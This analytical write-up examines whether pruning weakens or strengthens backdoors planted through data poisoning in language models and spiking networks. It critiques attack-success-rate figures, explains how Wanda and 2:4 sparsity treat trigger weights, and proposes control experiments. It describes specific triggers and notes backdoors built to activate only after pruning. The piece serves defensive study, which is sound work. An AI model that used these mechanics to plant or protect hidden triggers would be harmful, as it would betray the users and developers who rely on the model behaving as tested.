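In the unpruned models, the strongest sentiment backdoors had an ASR of 1 to 3% without the trigger. If 2% is typical, the gap between triggered and untriggered ASR was about 44 points before pruning. For the gap to widen at 90% sparsity, the untriggered ASR would have to be below 17% where the triggered ASR is 61%, and below 37% where it is 81%. *ToxScreen* reports no untriggered ASR for pruned models, so its figures can't show that pruning amplifies the backdoors.

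They give some reason to suspect a general shift instead. Sentiment steering worked in four of the six unpruned models but failed in OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, where even the strongest version had an ASR of 5% and 8%. Suppose pruning raised the ASR to 100% in the other four and changed nothing in these two. The average over all six would be

(4 × 100 + 5 + 8)/6 ≈ 69%.

Even if the backdoor worked every time in the other four models, the two models without a working backdoor would have to give strongly negative answers about 43% of the time for the average to reach 81%. Pruning could hardly have amplified a backdoor that those two had barely learned. This calculation assumes that the published average weights the six models equally, which the study doesn't specify. If the average left out the 70B model, four perfect backdoors would be just enough to reach 81%.

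The scoring could also produce such a shift. *ToxScreen* normally uses another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to judge whether an answer is dramatically negative as opposed to calm, neutral or professional. Broken or repetitive text fits neither description well, but the judge has to answer yes or no. In describing the pruning experiment, *ToxScreen* names only HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with its own classifier, as the source of the ASR. If the sentiment models answered those requests too, the grim subject matter could raise their scores. Having a person read a small sample of the pruned models' answers would help to settle this.

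Removing parts of a backdoored model can spread the attacker's behaviour to ordinary prompts. The forum post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* examines Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on poisoned data that taught them to answer the trigger "Current Year: 2024" with a fixed refusal. Up to 32 attention heads (about 3% of Llama-2's 1,024) were switched off, starting with those that contributed most to the backdoor. As more heads were switched off, both models began to refuse harmless requests that had no trigger.

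After the targeted damage, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of triggered prompts, although its ASR fell from 99.6% to 65.2%. The ASR counted only one exact phrase, and the model often used different wording, such as "We are sorry", so almost all of the drop came from the scoring. The model also refused more ordinary prompts, which narrowed the real gap between triggered and ordinary prompts. The trigger therefore mattered less, but refusal, the response the attacker wanted, became more common overall.

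Even without pruning, models with similar ASRs when the trigger is present can differ widely in how much the trigger raises the ASR. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models to answer harmful requests when a trigger word was present. With the same attack, Llama-2-13B-Chat had an ASR of 90.9% with the trigger and 9.1% without it, while Mistral-7B-Instruct had 89.8% and 57.9%. The trigger therefore raised the ASR by about 82 points for Llama but only 32 for Mistral.

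An experiment also needs to test other tokens in place of the trigger. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B from *ToxScreen*, the planted trigger made the model answer 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it answer 53%. If pruning makes a model more sensitive to any unusual token, it could widen the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts without strengthening the planted backdoor.

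These controls would need no new training, because the developers already have a clean version of every model, fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. They could prune both versions equally and test each on prompts with the trigger, with a random token and with neither. Reporting all the rates would also avoid a ceiling problem. Once 40% of untriggered answers are negative, the gap between the triggered and untriggered rates can't exceed 60 points, so it could shrink even if the trigger changed a larger share of the remaining answers.

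The models may not represent what a careful attacker would release. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted these backdoors with cheap fine-tuning, which also made the models easier to jailbreak in ordinary ways. They doubt that anyone would deploy such a model. A backdoor planted during the original training might share more components with the model's normal behavior, so pruning could affect it differently.

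### A timing trigger in spiking networks

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) pruned only until clean accuracy had fallen by about four points, which avoided most of the uncertainty about damaged models. They studied spiking neural networks, in which each neuron accumulates input over time and sends a pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. The networks classified recordings from a camera that registers each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate event.

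The trigger alters only the timing of events, for example by packing a whole recording into one short burst. The attacker applies it to training recordings that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. For handwritten digits, altering 59 of 60,000 recordings was enough for an ASR of 100%. A clean network assigned at most 1.2% of the altered recordings from other classes to the target class.

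To prune a network, Riaño's group measured how often each neuron in the last spiking layer fired on 2,000 clean recordings. They removed the least active neurons first, about 1% of the layer at a time. They didn't fine-tune the network afterwards, so further training couldn't restore or weaken the backdoor. The table gives the average and standard error over three training runs.

| Recordings | Network | Loss of clean accuracy, points | Drop in ASR, points |
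|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (N-MNIST) | Convolutional | 4 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Digits (N-MNIST) | Transformer | 4 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Hand gestures (DVS-Gesture) | Convolutional | 5 ± 1 | 25 ± 14 |
| Hand gestures (DVS-Gesture) | Transformer | 5 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Objects (CIFAR10-DVS) | Convolutional | 4 ± 0 | 12 ± 11 |
| Objects (CIFAR10-DVS) | Transformer | 4 ± 0 | 28 ± 27 |

The digit results are convincing evidence that a backdoor can survive pruning. The unpruned convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 99%, so the pruned one misclassified about 5% of clean test recordings. Even if it assigned all of those to the target class, the untriggered rate would be only about 6%. A general shift towards that class therefore can't explain a high ASR here, though it might in the heavily pruned language models.

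The results with nonzero drops are much less certain. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either way, so all three intervals include both zero and very large drops. Riaño and colleagues attribute the two largest drops to variation between training runs. That explanation fits the figures, but the drops could still be important.

For the transformer trained on object recordings, the standard error of the drop in ASR is almost as large as the mean drop of 28 points. If pruning never increased the ASR, nearly the whole drop must come from one of the three runs. The ASR would then have fallen by about 80 points in one network and hardly at all in the other two. Pruning a single downloaded model might therefore remove most of its backdoor or leave it untouched, depending on how that model's training went.

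The backdoor's strength before pruning may explain some of this variation. With the burst trigger, the three networks whose ASR didn't change after pruning had all started at 100%, while the other three had started at 63 to 84%, with more variation between runs. If the pruning test used this trigger, pruning weakened the backdoor only in the networks that had learned it less reliably. The pattern doesn't appear with the study's other effective trigger, which moves events towards the beginning of a recording.

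### Do the trigger and clean inputs share neurons?

Riaño and colleagues argue that the backdoor survives because clean-label poisoning doesn't alter the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. Pruning inactive neurons would then miss the backdoor.

The first part of this argument applies to every attack that only poisons data, including ordinary patches with changed labels, so it can't explain why this particular backdoor should avoid inactive neurons. The trigger may be a better explanation, because it keeps every event at its original pixel and changes only the timing, so triggered recordings stimulate the same inputs as clean ones. A white patch, by contrast, can introduce a pattern that clean images never contain.

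Another possible explanation is that the experiment pruned only the last spiking layer, just before the classification output. In that layer, a triggered recording may activate the same neurons as a genuine recording from the target class, because both must produce the same output. Earlier layers, which were not pruned, could still contain separate neurons that detect the trigger.

The study doesn't test the shared-neuron explanation, but doing so would be fairly easy with a known trigger. An experimenter could remove each neuron in every layer, one at a time, and measure the change in clean accuracy and ASR, much as Li, Jiang and Yi did for the filters of image networks. They could then search for the group of neurons whose removal lowers ASR most with a four-point loss in clean accuracy. If ASR stayed high even without that group, the backdoor and ordinary recognition would be hard to separate.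 If the backdoor disappeared, the problem would be that a low firing rate on clean data is a poor way to identify the neurons to prune.

A second comparison could keep the timing trigger but apply it to recordings from other classes and change their labels. If correct labels push the trigger into shared neurons, the backdoor trained with changed labels should be easier to prune away. If both backdoors survive pruning equally well, the cause is more likely to be the timing trigger or the layer.

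### Wanda and semi-structured sparsity

Pruning methods used to deploy language models also use activity on ordinary inputs. Wanda, a common one-shot method, runs a small sample of text through the model and scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of the input it receives. It removes the weights with the lowest scores and needs no retraining.

In the three-weight classifier, Wanda would remove the backdoor more reliably than magnitude pruning, which fails if the trigger is faint. If Wanda's sample contains only clean inputs, the trigger feature is always zero, so Wanda gives the trigger weight a score of zero, however large the weight is.

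Suppose instead that a share q of the n sample inputs contain the trigger. The clean weight in that example is 1, and the trigger weight is 2/c for a trigger of strength c. Measuring input size by the square root of the sum of squares, as Wanda does, gives these scores:

- clean weight: 1 × √n
- trigger weight: (2/c) × c√(qn) = 2√q × √n

The trigger's strength cancels out. At q = 1%, the trigger weight scores a fifth as high as the clean weight, and it outscores the clean weight only if more than a quarter of the sample contains the trigger.

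This advantage depends on the trigger using a weight that clean inputs hardly use. If a language model detects the trigger with features that ordinary text also activates, Wanda will give the weights behind those features high scores and keep them.

Tests on poisoned language models suggest that such sharing, or something with the same effect, is common. *BackdoorLLM* tested seven defences, including Wanda, and found them largely ineffective as a group, particularly against backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Some of the benchmark's attacks alter the weights directly, but the main ones work only through fine-tuning data.

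*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity, keeping four of every eight consecutive weights. Its attack uses natural phrases as triggers, such as "fast food", which makes the model recommend McDonald's. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack success rate before any defence was between 94 and 96% in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Standard defences, including pruning, reduced it only slightly and often left it above 60%. The 60% figure summarizes several defences, so it isn't an estimate for Wanda alone. It also doesn't show whether the pruned models recommended McDonald's more often without the trigger.

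SparseGPT, another one-shot method, also uses sample text, but it adjusts the remaining weights to limit how much pruning changes each layer's output on that text. This could help preserve a backdoor whose trigger shares features with ordinary text, but it doesn't directly protect one whose trigger never appears in the sample. The Wanda results are therefore not enough to predict how SparseGPT would affect a poisoned model.

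*Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2:4 pattern, which keeps the two largest of every four consecutive weights. Recent Nvidia chips can run models pruned this way up to twice as fast, but they gain little from zeros in irregular positions. This gives users a reason to choose exactly 50% sparsity.

2:4 pruning keeps the two largest weights in each group of four, so whether a weight survives depends only on its three neighbours. Suppose the large and small weights are randomly mixed, and a trigger weight is larger than 30% of the weights in its layer. Removing the smaller half of the whole layer would always delete it. Under 2:4, it survives if at most one neighbour is larger, and the probability of that is 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 ≈ 22%. By the same calculation, a weight larger than 70% of the others has about a 22% chance of being removed. A backdoor that uses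 many weights would therefore probably lose some large ones and keep some small ones, unless the software first rearranges the weights to preserve more of the large ones, as it often does.

All these experiments start from a backdoor that works in the dense model. But attackers who control training can also make backdoors that act only after pruning, as Guo and colleagues show for image classifiers and *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows for language models. Testing the dense model therefore does not show that the pruned model is free of backdoors.
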